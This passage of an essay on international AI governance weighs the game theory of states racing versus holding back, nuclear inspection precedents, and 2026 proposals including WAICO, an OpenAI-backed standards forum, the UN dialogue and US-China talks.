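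- Chance of 5%: racing alone is worth 5 − 1 = 4, more than the 3 from holding back together
- Chance of 10%: 5 − 2 = 3, the same
- Chance of 20%: 5 − 4 = 1, less

Above 10 per cent, a country that trusts the other to hold back does best to hold back too. If it expects the other to race, it will still race, because it faces the accident either way and would rather not also be behind. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. It is easier to solve than a prisoners' dilemma, because the two sides need confidence in each other more than they need penalties.

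Washington and Beijing may not agree on whether the danger from advanced AI is large. VOA reports that Trump said in November that the technology was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", while Bengio says science can't rule out catastrophic harm. A scientific panel could therefore matter a good deal, even without enforcement powers, if it persuaded both governments that the danger was large.

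### What nuclear inspection was built for

States that restrain themselves usually want inspectors, because they may suspect each other of cheating. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts and weighs the nuclear material that countries declare, seals containers and leaves cameras running between visits. Its inspectors try to detect whether a country has diverted enough material for one bomb, which is eight kilograms for plutonium. They aim to do this within about a month if the country could quickly turn the material into a weapon.

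The deadline matters because a country gains from cheating until it is detected. Suppose the figures above are monthly gains, leaving out the accident, and an agreement is expected to matter for 24 months. A country that cheats gains 5 − 3 = 2 a month until the other finds out. Then both race, and it loses 3 − 1 = 2 a month for the remaining months. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than 12 months. If the military value of a lead raises the gain from racing alone from 5 to 9, cheating gains 6 a month and is worthwhile if it stays hidden for more than 6 months. A frontier training run can take less than 6 months.

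In the 1980s Iraq pursued a bomb partly in undeclared buildings at a complex that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited regularly. They learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency later obtained wider rights of access in many countries. An inspector of AI development who saw only the data centres on a government's list could likewise miss work done elsewhere.

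Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons point out that AI is useful throughout the economy while a warhead has one purpose, that private companies build AI, that software is hard to detect, and that governments disagree about the danger. Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows what would fail. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, doubt that an AI agreement is likely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what stability means.

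The treaty also leaves its five recognised nuclear powers largely outside compulsory inspection. Agreements between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent for restraint by the leading powers themselves. The last of them, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and expired in February 2026. But missile silos stay in place, and each side knew roughly what the other's weapons did. A company can copy an AI model to another building overnight, and its rivals lack even a rough knowledge of what the model does.

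### The proposals in late 2026

Most current proposals would help with exchange or coordination. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, is the furthest along. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), and it now has 38 founding members. China announced in November that it was taking the lead in ratifying the agreement. Members have held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran asked for affordable access to models and computing power (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

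WAICO gives each member one vote and decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. In a commentary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Anna Sytnik (2026) notes that it has no standing scientific body, no compulsory arbitration and no member from the G7 or the EU. China has offered developing countries 5,000 training places and is to give 30 countries a weather-warning system. This is an exchange, so it could succeed without inspectors. But WAICO has no power over American companies, and it covers only civilian AI, which leaves out the military uses that worry the great powers most.

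Sytnik also describes the pressure on countries in between. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, and Washington has drafted a warning that members of both could lose their place in Pax Silica.

OpenAI's proposal has changed over the year. In May the company backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026)). At the G7 summit in June its chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched a standards forum. A colleague described it as a place for "the different democratic countries", which would seem to exclude China, and hoped that shared standards would help those countries keep their access to frontier models. A week earlier, the Trump administration had shut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum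 for advanced models* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the FSB, which he once chaired.

Altman repeated the idea of a US-led forum in the Financial Times on 2 July, and Chesterman and Hall complained that he did not mention the UN. The forum remained a proposal in September, when OpenAI was still calling for an American-led coalition (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). A G7 forum would suit common testing standards, because its members already trust each other and have regulators or institutes that could take part, but it could not arrange restraint without China. The G20, which set up the FSB, includes China, and Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency next year.

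Every government has a seat in the UN's process, which includes the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In consultations beforehand, governments were the only group whose top priority was help with building expertise, while most others put safety first (EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). That choice makes sense for most governments because they have no frontier laboratory to regulate. Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, found that the United States and China attended the Geneva meeting but were reluctant to make collective commitments. New co-chairs are preparing a second dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), and the panel plans a fuller report next year.

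Chesterman and Hall want to build on this with an international AI agency that would support common safety tests, collect incident reports and help governments train regulators. It would not license models. Countries such as Britain, India, Japan and the Gulf states could start it before the two leading powers join. Starting without them avoids a veto and could work well for testing methods. But the agency would depend on American and Chinese companies for the models it tested, unless its members made access to their markets conditional on cooperation.

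The World Internet Conference also puts the UN at the centre. Contributors to its 2025 plan came from Tencent and Alibaba Cloud, and also included foreign academics such as Hall. The plan calls for a global system that operates with authority. The UN panel and dialogue have since begun work, but they can only advise and discuss.

Only the direct talks between Washington and Beijing come close to restraint. In September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun, that the two sides were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and that they expected to compare ways of testing models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, from the Russian state outlet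 Sputnik). On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

A warning channel requires little of either side. It needs no inspectors, and a country that stays silent is no worse off than before. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. That August they banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which outsiders could detect. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. They did not limit their missiles until 1972. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a promise to give notice of the largest training runs, since the chips and electricity they use leave some trace that the other side could check.
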